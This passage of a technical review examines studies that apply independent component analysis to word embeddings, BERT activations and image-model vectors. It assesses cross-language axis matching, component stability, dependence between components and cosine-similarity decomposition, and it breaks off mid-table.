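The procedure gives every English axis a Spanish partner, even if no Spanish axis resembles it, so a pairing is evidence of a shared axis only if the correlation is high. Because the procedure matches the most correlated pair first, it can also miss the pairing with the highest total correlation. Suppose that English axis A correlates at 0.8 with Spanish axis 1 and at 0.7 with Spanish axis 2, while English axis B correlates at 0.75 with axis 1 and at 0.1 with axis 2. The procedure pairs A with 1 and B with 2, for a total of 0.9,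 although pairing A with 2 and B with 1 would give 1.45.

In a plot of the correlations between the 100 best-matched English and Spanish axes, the matched pairs form a clear diagonal of high values, and almost all other values are near zero. The matching procedure accounts for some of this pattern because it places the highest correlations on the diagonal, but chance alone would produce only small correlations. If the axes were unrelated, a correlation across about 5,000 words would typically be about 0.014 in size, and the largest of 90,000 would be around 0.06, or somewhat more if a few words with extreme values dominated both axes.

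The same procedure worked much less well for PCA. Matched axes correlated less strongly, and the correlations between unmatched axes were often far from zero. However, PCA axes can differ between two clouds of very similar shape. For example, if two axes are uncorrelated in one language, with variances of 1.00 and 0.98, and have the same variances but a covariance of 0.05 in another, the principal axes turn by 39 degrees. PCA's weaker result therefore implies only that axes defined by variance are a poor basis for the comparison, not that ICA has found something unusual.

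### The words in the heatmaps

Yamagiwa and colleagues also show the match as heatmaps of scores. For each of the 100 best-matched axes, they plotted the five highest-scoring English words that had translations in all six other languages, alongside those translations. The first five axes concern first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants and meals. The English words were chosen for their high scores, so the finding is that their translations also score high on the matching axes. The 500 English words are 1% of the English vocabulary and come from the best-matched third of the axes. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that the heatmaps cover few words and point to the correlations, which use thousands.

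*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) compares the word "boat" across all the languages. In every language's ICA vectors, its largest score is on the ship-and-sea axis, while the PCA vectors have no such axis.

The clouds of vectors are spikier in some languages than in others. Every ICA axis in every language had positive excess kurtosis, but the median was 30.1 for English and 11.8 for Chinese. Yamagiwa and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from the languages themselves or from how the vectors were trained.

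### Extending the comparison to BERT

To compare static embeddings with activations, Yamagiwa and colleagues ran sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark through BERT-base and collected 100,000 activations. They paired each activation with the English fastText vector of the same word. When computing correlations, they weighted each occurrence of a word by 1/k, where k is the number of times the word occurred, to keep common words from dominating. They then paired the axes as before.

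The best-matched axes again lined up clearly for ICA and poorly for PCA. The first five concern first names, community, ships and the sea, verbs, and numbers. Unlike static vectors, activations can also differ between uses of the same word. Two occurrences of "shore" meaning the edge of the sea scored high on the ship-and-sea axis, while a third, in "shore up", scored almost zero.

This result seems to conflict with that of Musil and Mareček, whose BERT components mostly reflected word pieces. The difference may arise because they averaged each word's activations, but the matching method may also explain it. BERT has 768 axes and fastText has 300, so 468 BERT axes were left unmatched. Correlations with fastText can only use tokens that fastText also lists as words, so components that respond to fragments of words would tend to be among the unmatched axes. The other 300 can be matched without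 interpreting these.

### Extending the comparison to images

For images, Yamagiwa and colleagues took 100 pictures from each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They ran all 100,000 through five image models and took the vectors from the second-to-last layer. The models were ViT-Base and Swin-S (768 dimensions each), ResNet-18 (512), ResMLP-12 (384) and RegNetY-200MF (368). Each picture has a vector in every model, so they didn't need a dictionary to match vectors across models.

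They matched the axes of each model with those of ViT-Base and kept the ViT-Base axes that had a partner in all four other models, which left 276 axes for ICA and 292 for PCA. PCA has the higher count, so these counts are not evidence that ICA's axes are more widely shared. If the smaller models' axes had been matched at random, 768 × (384/768) × (512/768) × (368/768) ≈ 123 ViT-Base axes would still have had a partner in all four models. The evidence for ICA is again the strength of the correlations, which were clearly higher for ICA than for PCA between ViT-Base and ResMLP-12.

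To connect images with words, they paired each picture with each word in its class name, so a picture from the class "king snake" formed one pair with "king" and another with "snake". They then matched the axes of ViT-Base with those of English fastText. In one matched pair, pictures of bottles and beer score high on the ViT-Base axis, and the words "beer", "bottle" and "wine" score high on the fastText axis. Pictures of alcoholic drinks also score high on the corresponding axes of ResMLP-12, Swin-S and RegNetY-200MF.

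Shared training could explain some of this agreement. The ViT-Base model comes from CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, so its correspondence with word vectors is not surprising. Yamagiwa and colleagues counter that ResMLP-12 and Swin-S also align well with fastText, though neither was trained on captions. But these two, like ResNet-18 and RegNetY-200MF, are standard ImageNet classifiers, trained to distinguish the same classes that the test images came from. Models trained without labels on other images would better test whether the axes depend on those classes.

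### The translation test

Translation is a more demanding test than correlation, which compares one pair of axes at a time, because a word and its translation must have similar scores across all 300 axes. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested translation from English into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Russian. For each language, they took 1,500 English words from the test part of the MUSE dictionaries and, for each word, found the closest of 50,000 words in the other language. The match counted as correct if the dictionary listed it as a translation.

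They measured closeness with CSLS, a corrected cosine similarity from *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017). Some words are close to a great many others and would turn up as the answer far too often. CSLS replaces the cosine of two words x and y with

2cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y),

where r is a word's average cosine with its nearest neighbours in the other language. A word that is close to everything has a high r and loses its advantage.

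For ICA and PCA, they transformed each language separately and reordered the axes using the pairing procedure above. They compared these with two supervised methods, which learn a matrix W from the training pairs. The rows of X are the English vectors, and the rows of Y are the vectors of their translations. Least squares finds the W that minimises ‖XW − Y‖², the total squared distance between the mapped English vectors and their targets. Procrustes minimises the same distance but requires W to be orthogonal.

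They ran the test on the 157-language fastText collection, from which the seven languages above came, and on fastText vectors that MUSE had already aligned across languages. They repeated it after multiplying each language's vectors by its own random matrix. The table gives the average accuracy over the five languages, in percent:

| Method | 157 languages, original | 157 languages, distorted | MUSE, original | MUSE, distorted |
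|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 84.72 | 55.28 | 78.91 | 51.44 |
| Procrustes | 84.95 | 18.72 | 78.41 | 20.19 |
| ICA | 19.48 | 18.60 | 43.27 | 43.31 |
| PCA | 0.92 | 0.64 | 2.13 | 0.40 |

If each word had one translation, a random guess among 50,000 words would be right about once in 50,000 tries. An accuracy of 19.48% is therefore strong evidence that the ICA axes of different languages have much in common, although about four out of five lookups failed. On the original 157-language vectors, ICA's accuracy ranged from 27.20% for Spanish to 11.33% for Russian. Least squares reached 74.33% for Russian.

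### Why the distortion doesn't affect ICA

The random matrix is Q = MLN, where M and N have Gaussian random entries and L is a diagonal matrix of random positive factors. Multiplying by Q rotates the cloud of vectors and stretches it by different amounts in different directions, so words that were close together may end up far apart.

If X = SA, then XQ = S(AQ), so the distortion changes the mixing matrix from A to AQ and leaves the scores S unchanged. In principle, the scores are also preserved if the data don't follow the ICA model. If Z is the whitened version of X and Z′ is the whitened version of XQ, then Z′ = ZB for some matrix B, because Q is invertible. Both are white, so B must be orthogonal, which means they differ only by a rotation. FastICA searches over all rotations, so the possible sets of scores are the same before and after the distortion, and so are the least Gaussian ones.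 In practice it can stop at a different local maximum of non-Gaussianity, which is probably why ICA's accuracy on Spanish fell from 27.20% to 22.73%.

Procrustes lacks this protection because an orthogonal matrix cannot undo stretching. The least-squares map can, but the distortion still affects how its output is scored. If Q₁ distorts the English vectors and Q₂ distorts those of the other language, the best map becomes Q₁⁻¹WQ₂ (ignoring the rescaling of the vectors before the fit). It sends the English words to XWQ₂, which are the old predictions distorted in the same way as the target vectors. The map loses nothing, but the cosines between predictions and targets change, so the nearest word is often a different one.

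The table has no row for Procrustes on whitened vectors, which would be the natural comparison. By the argument above, whitening reduces the distortion to a rotation, which Procrustes can undo exactly, so its accuracy would be the same with or without the distortion. Whitened Procrustes could also produce the same rotation as ICA with axis pairing, or one that fits the training pairs better. The results on distorted vectors therefore compare ICA, which includes whitening, with supervised methods that were run without it.

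Yamagiwa and colleagues attribute ICA's higher accuracy on the MUSE vectors, 43.27% against 19.48%, to their prior alignment. The same argument casts doubt on this explanation, because ICA could not benefit from the alignment if it was done with an invertible linear map. Indeed, ICA still reached 43.31% on the distorted vectors, whose alignment the random matrices had destroyed. Another possible cause is the text used to train the vectors. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, point out that the MUSE vectors come from Wikipedia, whose editions cover much of the same ground, whereas the 157-language vectors also draw on general web pages. But the supervised methods did slightly worse on the MUSE vectors, so the text can't fully explain ICA's higher accuracy.

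### Is ICA comparable to supervised methods?

Yamagiwa and colleagues' conclusion that ICA "performed comparably to the supervised baselines" holds only for Procrustes on distorted vectors, where ICA equals Procrustes on one collection and beats it on the other. On the original vectors, which are the ones people use, Procrustes reaches 84.95% and ICA 19.48%. Least squares is ahead of ICA in all four columns.

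ICA's result also depends on some supervision, according to the study's appendix. The fit uses one language at a time, but pairing the axes across languages requires the same training dictionary that the supervised methods use. ICA uses much less information from the dictionary, however, because it needs only an order for 300 fixed axes, while Procrustes uses the dictionary to fit an orthogonal matrix with 44,850 degrees of freedom.

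Other methods need no dictionary. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* reports up to 83.3% for translation between Spanish and English. It learns a linear map by adversarial training, in which one network is trained to distinguish mapped vectors from real ones and the map is adjusted until the network can't. It then uses the map to build a dictionary for a Procrustes fit. This method uses both languages together, which Yamagiwa and colleagues deliberately avoid. Their test supports the claim that each language's embeddings contain some of the same axes on their own, but ICA is much less accurate at translating words.

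### Which components come back in a second run?

The comparison across languages assumes that ICA gives stable axes within one language. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, tested this on English, Japanese and Chinese embeddings from the same fastText collection. They again used 50,000 words per language, including 6,903 dictionary words common to all three.

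They used Icasso, a method that runs ICA repeatedly and groups similar components. Ten runs gave 3,000 components per language. The similarity of two components is the absolute value of their correlation across words, so a flipped sign makes no difference. Starting from 3,000 groups of one, Icasso repeatedly merges the two most similar groups, and Li and colleagues stopped at 300. Each group then receives a quality index:

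quality = average similarity within the group − average similarity to all components outside it.

A component that appears unchanged in all ten runs and resembles no other component has an index near 1. If each run divides part of the space differently, the components from that part form loose groups with a low index.

The index fell sharply below 0.8, so Li and colleagues used this value as the cutoff for stability. Of the 300 components in each language, 118 (39%) were stable for English, 104 (35%) for Chinese and 64 (21%) for Japanese. By this standard, most axes in a single run of ICA on these vectors are not reproducible. This fits Musil and Mareček's comparison of two runs, in which mainly the interpretable components recurred. The translation test counted all 300 axes equally, although many might have come out differently in another run.

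The runs used the same vectors, so the index measures whether FastICA finds the same component across runs. A component could be perfectly stable by this measure and still be absent from vectors trained on other texts.

### Which components match between languages?

Li and colleagues then represented each group by its most central component and looked for matches between languages. They took the best 118 groups from every language, so the Japanese set included 54 components below the limit of 0.8 and the Chinese set included 14.

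They decided which matches were real using a test that Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2013) developed for brain scans in *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency*. In the original test, ICA runs separately on each person's scans, and a component counts as reliable if it appears in more than one person. Here each language takes the place of a person. The null hypothesis is that the languages' underlying components are unrelated and that ICA has returned only a random rotation of them.

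Let γ be the correlation between a component of one language and a component of another. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar approximate the distribution of γ² under the null hypothesis by a beta distribution with parameters ½ and (ñ − 1)/2, where

ñ = 1/(average of γ² over all pairs of components).

Rotating the components does not change the sum of all the γ², so one can estimate this average from the actual data instead of from many random rotations. If correlations are generally small, ñ is large and even a modest correlation stands out.

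With thousands of possible matches, some will look significant by chance, so the test sets two thresholds. A stricter one applies to starting a new cluster of matching components, and a looser one to adding a component from another language. Li and colleagues set both error rates at 1%. They found the following clusters:

| Languages in the cluster | Clusters | Components |
|---|---|---|
| English, Japanese and Chinese | 26 | 78 |
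| Japanese and Chinese only | 10 | 20 |
| English and Japanese only | 7 | 14 |
| English and Chinese only | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 47 | 120 |

The 120 components are 34% of the 354 that entered the test. Of the 300 English axes, 37 have a partner in at least one of the two other languages, and 26 have one in both. Of the remaining 263, 182 never entered the test and 81 were tested but had no partner. The clusters that span all three languages cover themes such as fishing, religion, film, mathematics and the army.

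A statistically significant match between axes can still be weak. A correlation of 0.147 was enough to start a cluster, and 0.111 was enough to join one. At 0.147, the scores on one axis account for about 2% of the variance of the other. The true resemblance may be greater. Only the 6,903 dictionary words have a counterpart in the other languages, but Li and colleagues describe the matrices for the test as having 50,000 columns. If the correlations were computed over all 50,000, the unmatched words would have lowered them.

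Five people who knew all three languages also judged whether the top words of matched axes belonged to the same category. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among judges that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.364. Li and colleagues interpret this as fair agreement between the axes and human judgment, but kappa only measures how much the judges agreed with one another, and they could have agreed that the axes did not match. The share of "yes" answers can be estimated from the agreement expected by chance, which was 0.531. For yes-or-no answers, this equals p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of "yes" answers, so p must have been either 62% or 38%. Even at the higher figure, more than a third of the answers rejected the match.

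Li and colleagues also tried BERT, using translated transcripts of TED talks, but ICA did not converge, which they attribute to the small amount of data. The evidence for the match between BERT and fastText therefore comes from the English experiment by Yamagiwa and colleagues.

### How universal are the axes?

Both studies give evidence that languages share some axes. The 26 clusters found by Li and colleagues passed a statistical test in three languages, two of them unrelated to English, and the translation accuracies are far too high to be due to chance. But "nearly universal" describes the best-matched axes much better than all 300. Both methods also need translations to find the shared axes. Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest that axes might instead be matched by comparing the distributions of their scores, but leave this to future work.

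The choice of texts is harder to rule out as an explanation. Web pages and encyclopedias in every large language discuss countries, ships, food and football, so an axis for ships may reflect what people everywhere write about as much as how languages organise meaning. Søgaard and colleagues found that the adversarial method of *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* did much worse when the two languages' texts came from different domains, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents. No comparable experiment exists for ICA. One could fit ICA separately to English news, English medical texts and Spanish medical texts, and see whether changing the language or changing the domain makes more axes disappear.

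The choice of languages matters too. Søgaard and colleagues found that the adversarial method translated 81.89% of test words correctly from English into Spanish, but almost none into Estonian, Finnish or Greek. Using a Finnish corpus of 1.7 billion words did not help. The training method was partly at fault, since starting from words spelled identically in both languages raised accuracy to 28% for Finnish and 31% for Estonian, though this is still far below the figure for Spanish. Søgaard and colleagues also compared the nearest-neighbour relations among frequent English nouns with those among their Spanish translations, and found them identical in only one of ten samples. A single changed neighbour is enough to fail this test, but the result shows that the word vectors of even related languages do not form exactly the same shape.

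More recent work on shared geometry concerns vectors for whole passages of text and does not use ICA. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a network to translate vectors between embedding models without any paired examples. The translated vectors were matched to the right one of 8,192 candidates in 82% to 100% of cases, but on medical records accuracy fell to about 10% or less for some pairs of models. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, matched or exceeded most of these results on the original type of text with a linear map. If two models' vectors differed only by an invertible linear map, ICA would find the same components in both, just as it finds the same components after the random distortion. Dar mentions ICA axes as possible reference points for aligning the models but uses clusters of vectors instead.

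## Are the components independent?

The theorem that ICA recovers the true sources assumes that the sources are independent. This is doubtful for words, because texts about food often mention drink, and texts about proteins often mention acids. Whitening removes all correlation between components, but uncorrelated components can still tend to be large for the same words.

### Uncorrelated but dependent

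Suppose that 10,000 words have scores on two components. On each component, 50 words score 10, another 50 score −10 and the rest score 0, which gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the components were independent, about one word would have a nonzero score on both, because 1% of 1% of 10,000 is 1. Suppose instead that four words do, with scores of (10, 10), (10, −10), (−10, 10) and (−10, −10). The products of these pairs sum to zero, so the correlation is zero. The components are still dependent, because 4% of the words with a nonzero score on the first component also have one on the second, compared with 1% of all words.

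As in the first section's example, the dependence shows up in the squares. The average of y₁²y₂² is 4 × 10² × 10²/10,000 = 4, compared with 1 under independence. In this example, the average also equals the ratio of the actual overlap to the overlap expected by chance.

Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, computed this average, which they call the higher-order correlation, for every pair of components in a 300-dimensional word2vec embedding. They trained the vectors on text8 and averaged over its full vocabulary of 253,854 words. The table gives some of their values, with each component named after its top word:

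| Pair of components | E(Sᵢ²Sⱼ²) |
|---|---|
| [dna] and [acid] | 2.323 |
| [blood] and [infectious] | 2.158 |
| [blood] and [disorder] | 2.124 |
| [greek] and [goddess] | 1.997 |
| [dishes] and [beer] | 1.927 |
| [cars] and [combustion] | 1.785 |
| [blood] and [s], a component of very common words | 0.996 |
| [dishes] and [statesman] | 0.990 |

The 300 components form 44,850 pairs, and the 60 most dependent pairs all have values of at least 1.785, which are too large to be explained by chance. If two independent components each had an excess kurtosis of 30, about the median that Yamagiwa and colleagues found for English fastText vectors, the average over 253,854 words would have a standard error of about 0.07. A value of 1.785 would then be 12 standard errors above 1.

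A few odd words don't cause the dependence either. The six words that contribute most to the value for [dna] and [acid] together add only 0.07 to the average of 2.323. The largest contributor is "ribose", a sugar found in RNA. The product of its squared scores is 3,755.7, so it scores about 8 on each component if the two scores are similar.

The dependence is specific to certain pairs of components. Oyama and colleagues found that the components in the most dependent pairs also have other partners with which their values are very close to 1. A common scale factor would not produce this pattern. If some words had longer vectors than others, their scores would be large on all components, and every pair would have a value above 1.

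### What the dependent pairs have in common

To test whether dependent components are related in meaning, Oyama and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o mini as a judge. For each of the 100 most skewed components, they gave it the component's top five words and two other lists, one from the component with the highest higher-order correlation to it and one from a random component among the 30% with the lowest. GPT-4o mini rated the highly correlated component as more closely related in 69.0% of comparisons and the random one in 27.0%, with no decision in the rest. When they used the fifth most correlated component instead of the most correlated, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%. Dependent components therefore tend to be related in meaning, but not always, and the tendency weakens quickly further down the ranking.

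Some dependent pairs probably have a high value because a word has two senses. The component [element], whose top words include "metals" and "uranium", has a value of 1.824 with a component led by the algebra terms "morphisms" and "homomorphism". Chemists and algebraists both use the word "element". [plants] also depends strongly on [families], although the top words of [families] include "household". The words that contribute most to this pair are names of plant groups such as "rosid" and "betulaceae", and botanists classify plants into families.

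Oyama and colleagues also drew the dependencies as a tree. They treated each of the 150 components with the most coherent top words as a point, and used the higher-order correlation between two components as the strength of their link. They then added links from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would close a loop, until all 150 points were connected. The result is a maximum spanning tree, which keeps 149 of the 11,175 possible links. In it, [spacecraft], [aircraft] and [ship] are neighbours, as are [license], [windows] and [cpu]. Because the tree has to connect every point, it also contains weak links, such as one of strength 1.306 between a component for "less", "than" and "more" and one for "names", "various" and "include".

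The tree has some predictive value. Oyama and colleagues built one for all 300 components, divided it into clusters and replaced the components in each cluster with their average. With 10 clusters, the shortened vectors correlated at 0.18 with human judgments of word similarity, compared with 0.12 for random clusters. For principal components, the figures were 0.13 and 0.12. With 100 clusters, ICA's advantage had shrunk to 0.31 against 0.29.

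### Do ICA algorithms select for sparsity?

If ICA returns meaningful components that are not independent, it may be working for some other reason. Researchers who study brain scans have argued about this since 2009. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity over time in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels, and ICA separates the recording into maps of activity, each with its own time course. In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) point out that there is no physical reason for the maps to be independent. They argue that FastICA and InfoMax, another popular ICA algorithm, work on brain scans because the maps are sparse, meaning each involves only a small share of the voxels.

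The main evidence from Daubechies and colleagues comes from simulated pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. Each of two sources was a picture with one active rectangle, whose pixels had higher values on average than the background. The rectangles covered 15% and 20% of the picture. If the rectangles overlap in 3% of the pixels, the sources are independent, since 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03. If the rectangles don't overlap, the sources are dependent, because a pixel active in one is never active in the other. They mixed the two sources and used both algorithms to separate them. With one choice of pixel values, both algorithms failed on the independent sources but succeeded on the dependent ones. When the rectangles covered 4% and 5% of the picture, both succeeded at every degree of overlap.

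They then ran a similar experiment on three people, who watched two flashing wedges on a disc while in the scanner. The algorithms were hardly better at recovering the two responses when the wedges overlapped by the amount that makes them independent. They did better when the analysis covered the whole brain instead of only the region that responds to the disc. Adding unresponsive voxels makes the responses sparser but also less independent.

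Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that the failures came from the shape of the sources' distributions. A source with a medium-sized rectangle has one cluster of values for the background and another for the active pixels. This gives it two humps and an excess kurtosis near zero, like a Gaussian, while both algorithms were set up for single-humped, heavy-tailed sources. Calhoun and colleagues repeated the simulation with independent sources and added a case in which the active area covered almost the whole picture. They also tried ICA-EBM, an algorithm that adapts to many shapes of distribution. An error of 0 is perfect separation, and they count anything below 0.1 as good:

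| Active area | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA error | ICA-EBM error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.146 | 0.049 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.310 | 0.009 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.018 | 0.015 |

FastICA did best on the very large area, which is the least sparse by the definition of Daubechies and colleagues. ICA-EBM succeeded in all four cases. Calhoun and colleagues also refute the claim by Daubechies and colleagues that ICA had separated Gaussian sources because they were sparse. Those sources were mixtures of a narrow and a wide Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis above 3, so ICA should be able to separate them.

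The reply shows that the failures are not evidence against independence, but it does not refute all of the original argument. ICA centres its data, so if nearly all pixels are active, the few background pixels are the ones far from the mean. The very large area is therefore sparse in the sense relevant to FastICA, since a few values are extreme and the rest are close to zero. Calhoun and colleagues also used only independent sources in their new simulations, so these don't test what happens when sources are dependent. Both sides agree that ICA can separate some dependent sources, which Calhoun and colleagues say was already well known.

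Word embeddings have heavy-tailed components, so they resemble the small rectangles much more than the medium ones, and the failures on near-Gaussian sources are not a concern. But the algorithms recovered the sources in the small rectangles whether or not those sources were independent. Nameable axes in an embedding are therefore evidence of sparse structure, but they give little indication of whether that structure consists of independent sources. The argument of Daubechies and colleagues better explains why the word components look as they do, even though FastICA also makes them as independent as it can, as Calhoun and colleagues maintain.

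### Can ICA recover dependent sources?

Wang and Seigal show where the proof that ICA recovers its sources uses independence. The fourth-order cumulants of the sources, which are combinations of their moments, form a table with four indices. If the sources are independent, every entry that involves two different sources is zero. For whitened components, one of these entries is E(Sᵢ²Sⱼ²) − 1, so the values from Oyama and colleagues directly measure how far the components depart from the proof's assumption. For [dna] and [acid], the entry is 1.323, whereas independence would make it 0.

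How much harm this does depends on the size of the other entries. The first section derived the excess kurtosis along an axis at angle θ to one of two independent sources. If the sources are dependent but the averages of s₁³s₂ and s₁s₂³ are still zero, the formula gains one term:

excess kurtosis of y = cos⁴θ·κ₁ + sin⁴θ·κ₂ + 6cos²θ sin²θ·(h − 1), where h = E(s₁²s₂²).

With κ₁ = κ₂ = 30 and h = 1, the kurtosis falls from 30 at either source to 15 halfway between them. With h = 2.323, it falls only to 17, and the peaks stay exactly on the sources, as they would for any h below 1 + 30/3 = 11. Moderate dependence can therefore leave strong peaks in place, at least when kurtosis is the measure.

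Mathematicians have proved more general results. *Non-Independent Components Analysis* (2022) gives conditions on the higher moments that are weaker than independence but still determine the sources up to order and sign. These conditions cover, for example, sources that share a common variance and so tend to be large together. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) shows that sources are almost always identifiable under any condition between full independence and pairwise mean independence, which requires only that the average of one source be the same whatever the value of another.

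The four overlapping words in the example at the start of this section satisfy pairwise mean independence, because their signs balance. Real word components probably don't satisfy it, because "ribose" and similar words score high on both [dna] and [acid], so words with a high score on [dna] are likely to have an above-average score on [acid]. The averages of s₁³s₂ and s₁s₂³ may then be nonzero, and the peaks can move away from the sources.

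Whitening also distorts the components when the true sources are correlated, because it forces the components to be uncorrelated. Suppose two topics each cover 1% of words, and each source indicates whether a word belongs to its topic. If the topics overlap 2.3 times as often as chance would produce, their correlation is only 0.013, and the distortion is negligible. But if they share 30% of their words, the correlation is 0.29, and ICA has to turn the two axes a total of 17 degrees away from the sources in whitened space. Oyama and colleagues' higher-order correlations cannot detect this distortion, because they are computed on the components after whitening has removed the correlation.

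The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a component such as [dna] is a true source of the embedding. The component may still be a stable and useful axis, since FastICA can find one even when the sources aren't independent. For the same reason, Li and colleagues' finding that some components recur across runs isn't evidence that those components are independent.

Other tests could distinguish a recovered source from an axis that is merely stable. One is to simulate embeddings from known sources, with the kurtosis and overlaps of real topics, and check how closely FastICA recovers them. Another is to change the measure of non-Gaussianity. If the ICA model holds and there are enough data, kurtosis and log cosh lead to the same axes, but if the sources are dependent, they can lead to different ones. The gap between varimax and FastICA on the same whitened vectors hints at such a disagreement,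 although a few extreme words could also explain it. A third test is to remove the words that two topics share, such as "ribose", and fit ICA again. Unlike the axis of a true source, an axis that depends on the overlap should then move.

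## What do the components show about word similarity and embedding quality?

Components can help explain why two words have similar vectors, even if the components aren't independent sources. The usual measure of similarity, the cosine, is a single number that doesn't show what the words have in common. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira split the cosine into one contribution per component.

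### Splitting a cosine into products

They used 300-dimensional GloVe vectors for 400,000 words, whitened them, rotated them with FastICA and divided each word's vector by its length. If ŝᵢ is the resulting vector for word i, then

cos(i, j) = ŝᵢ₁ŝⱼ₁ + ŝᵢ₂ŝⱼ₂ + … + ŝᵢ₃₀₀ŝⱼ₃₀₀.

A product is large and positive only if both words have large scores of the same sign on that component. For "ultraviolet" and "light", the four largest products are these:

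| Component | Score of "ultraviolet" | Score of "light" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| [spectrum] | 0.535 | 0.554 | 0.296 |
| [chemistry] | 0.265 | 0.114 | 0.030 |
| [function words] | about 0.06 | 0.379 | 0.022 |
| [boxing] | about 0.06 | 0.230 | 0.014 |

The cosine of the two words is 0.485, and [spectrum] alone contributes 61% of it. With PCA axes, the cosine is also 0.485, but the five largest products are between 0.017 and 0.024 and add up to only 21% of the total. None of these five axes has a recognisable theme.

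The total must be the same because the ICA vectors are a rotation of the PCA vectors. If ẑᵢ is the PCA vector of word i, written as a row and scaled to length 1, then ŝᵢ = ẑᵢR for an orthogonal matrix R, and

ŝᵢŝⱼᵀ = ẑᵢRRᵀẑⱼᵀ = ẑᵢẑⱼᵀ.

A rotation changes how the cosine similarity of two vectors is divided among the axes, but not the total. In two dimensions, for example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have coordinate products of 0.6 and 0, so their cosine is 0.6. After a 45-degree rotation, the vectors are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.14, 0.99), and the products are −0.1 and 0.7, which still add up to 0.6.

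The small products are not evidence of shared meaning. "Light" probably scores high on [boxing] because of weight classes such as light heavyweight, which are unrelated to "ultraviolet". The score of 0.06 for "ultraviolet" is a typical size for one of 300 scores. The decomposition applies only to the whitened vectors, whose cosines generally differ from those of the original GloVe vectors.

### Which contributions are large enough to interpret?

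To choose a cutoff, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira compare each score with what a randomly oriented vector would produce. In d dimensions, the coordinates of such a vector approximately follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The p-value of a score ŝ is then Φ(−√d·ŝ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The product z of two independent scores has the density

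(d/π)·K₀(d|z|),

where K₀ is a modified Bessel function, and its standard deviation is 1/d. They multiply each p-value by 300 because there are 300 axes to choose from (the Bonferroni correction), and select an axis if the result is below 0.05. For a single score in 300 dimensions, this puts the cutoff at about 0.207.

By this rule, "ultraviolet" has three significant components, [spectrum], [chemistry] and [space], while "light" has [spectrum], [function words] and [boxing]. The pair has two, [spectrum] and [chemistry]. The selections are not always consistent, since [chemistry] is significant for the pair but not for "light" alone. A significant axis also doesn't necessarily have a nameable meaning, because the largest PCA product, 0.024, passes the test with a corrected p-value of 0.033.

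The p-values are also hard to interpret because they assume that the scores are normally distributed. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira support this assumption by reporting that the histogram of scores follows the normal curve closely and that the variance is 1/300.005. But the variance would be close to 1/300 for any distribution with a mean near zero, because the squares of each word's 300 scores add up to 1. The test depends on the far tail, where the normal distribution fits badly. Under the normal distribution, a score of 0.535 or more has a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, so it should not occur even once among the 120 million scores in the data. Extreme scores do occur, because FastICA chooses its axes to produce them. A tiny p-value therefore shows that a word's vector is not randomly oriented relative to an axis, as expected for the top words of any ICA axis. To estimate how often unrelated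 words share a component by chance, one could compute the same products for many random pairs and count how many are at least as large as the observed product.

### How many products does a similarity need?

"Ultraviolet" and "light" are a single, well-chosen pair. For a broader test, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira kept only the p largest products for each pair of words, set the rest to zero and used the sum in place of the cosine. The earlier test with k scores per word chose components separately for each word, while this one chooses them for the pair. They averaged the results over eight word-similarity data sets and 30 types of analogy:

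| Products kept (p) | Similarity, PCA | Similarity, ICA | Analogies, PCA | Analogies, ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 300 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Ten ICA products retain 83% of the full correlation with human similarity judgments, compared with 58% for PCA. On analogies, ten products retain only 41% of the full accuracy, and the two methods differ little with 50 or more products.

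The sum of the top products is useful for ranking word pairs. Across the pairs in the similarity tests, the sum of the top ten products correlates with the full cosine at 0.876 for ICA and 0.761 for PCA. The sum doesn't estimate the cosine itself, because the selection drops negative products first. If all scores were Gaussian, the positive products of two unrelated words would add up to about 1/π = 0.32, and the negative products would cancel them in the full cosine.

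### Searching with components and removing them

Because the cosine is a sum over components, one can also search for words that combine chosen meanings. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira built vectors with equal scores on a few components and zeros elsewhere, and looked up the closest words. Combining [food] with [animals] returned "chicken", "meat" and "fish", and combining [food] with [plants] returned "vegetables", "tomato" and "potatoes". All three returned "mushrooms", "fruits" and "figs", with lower cosines. These examples are hand-picked, like the combinations in the earlier studies.

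They also removed one component from a word. The top words on one axis are "her", "wife", "mother", "daughter" and "actress", so they named it [female] and set the score of "woman" on it to zero. This subtracts one product from each of the word's similarities:

| Word | Similarity to "woman" | After removing [female] |
|---|---|---|
| girl | 0.691 | 0.595 |
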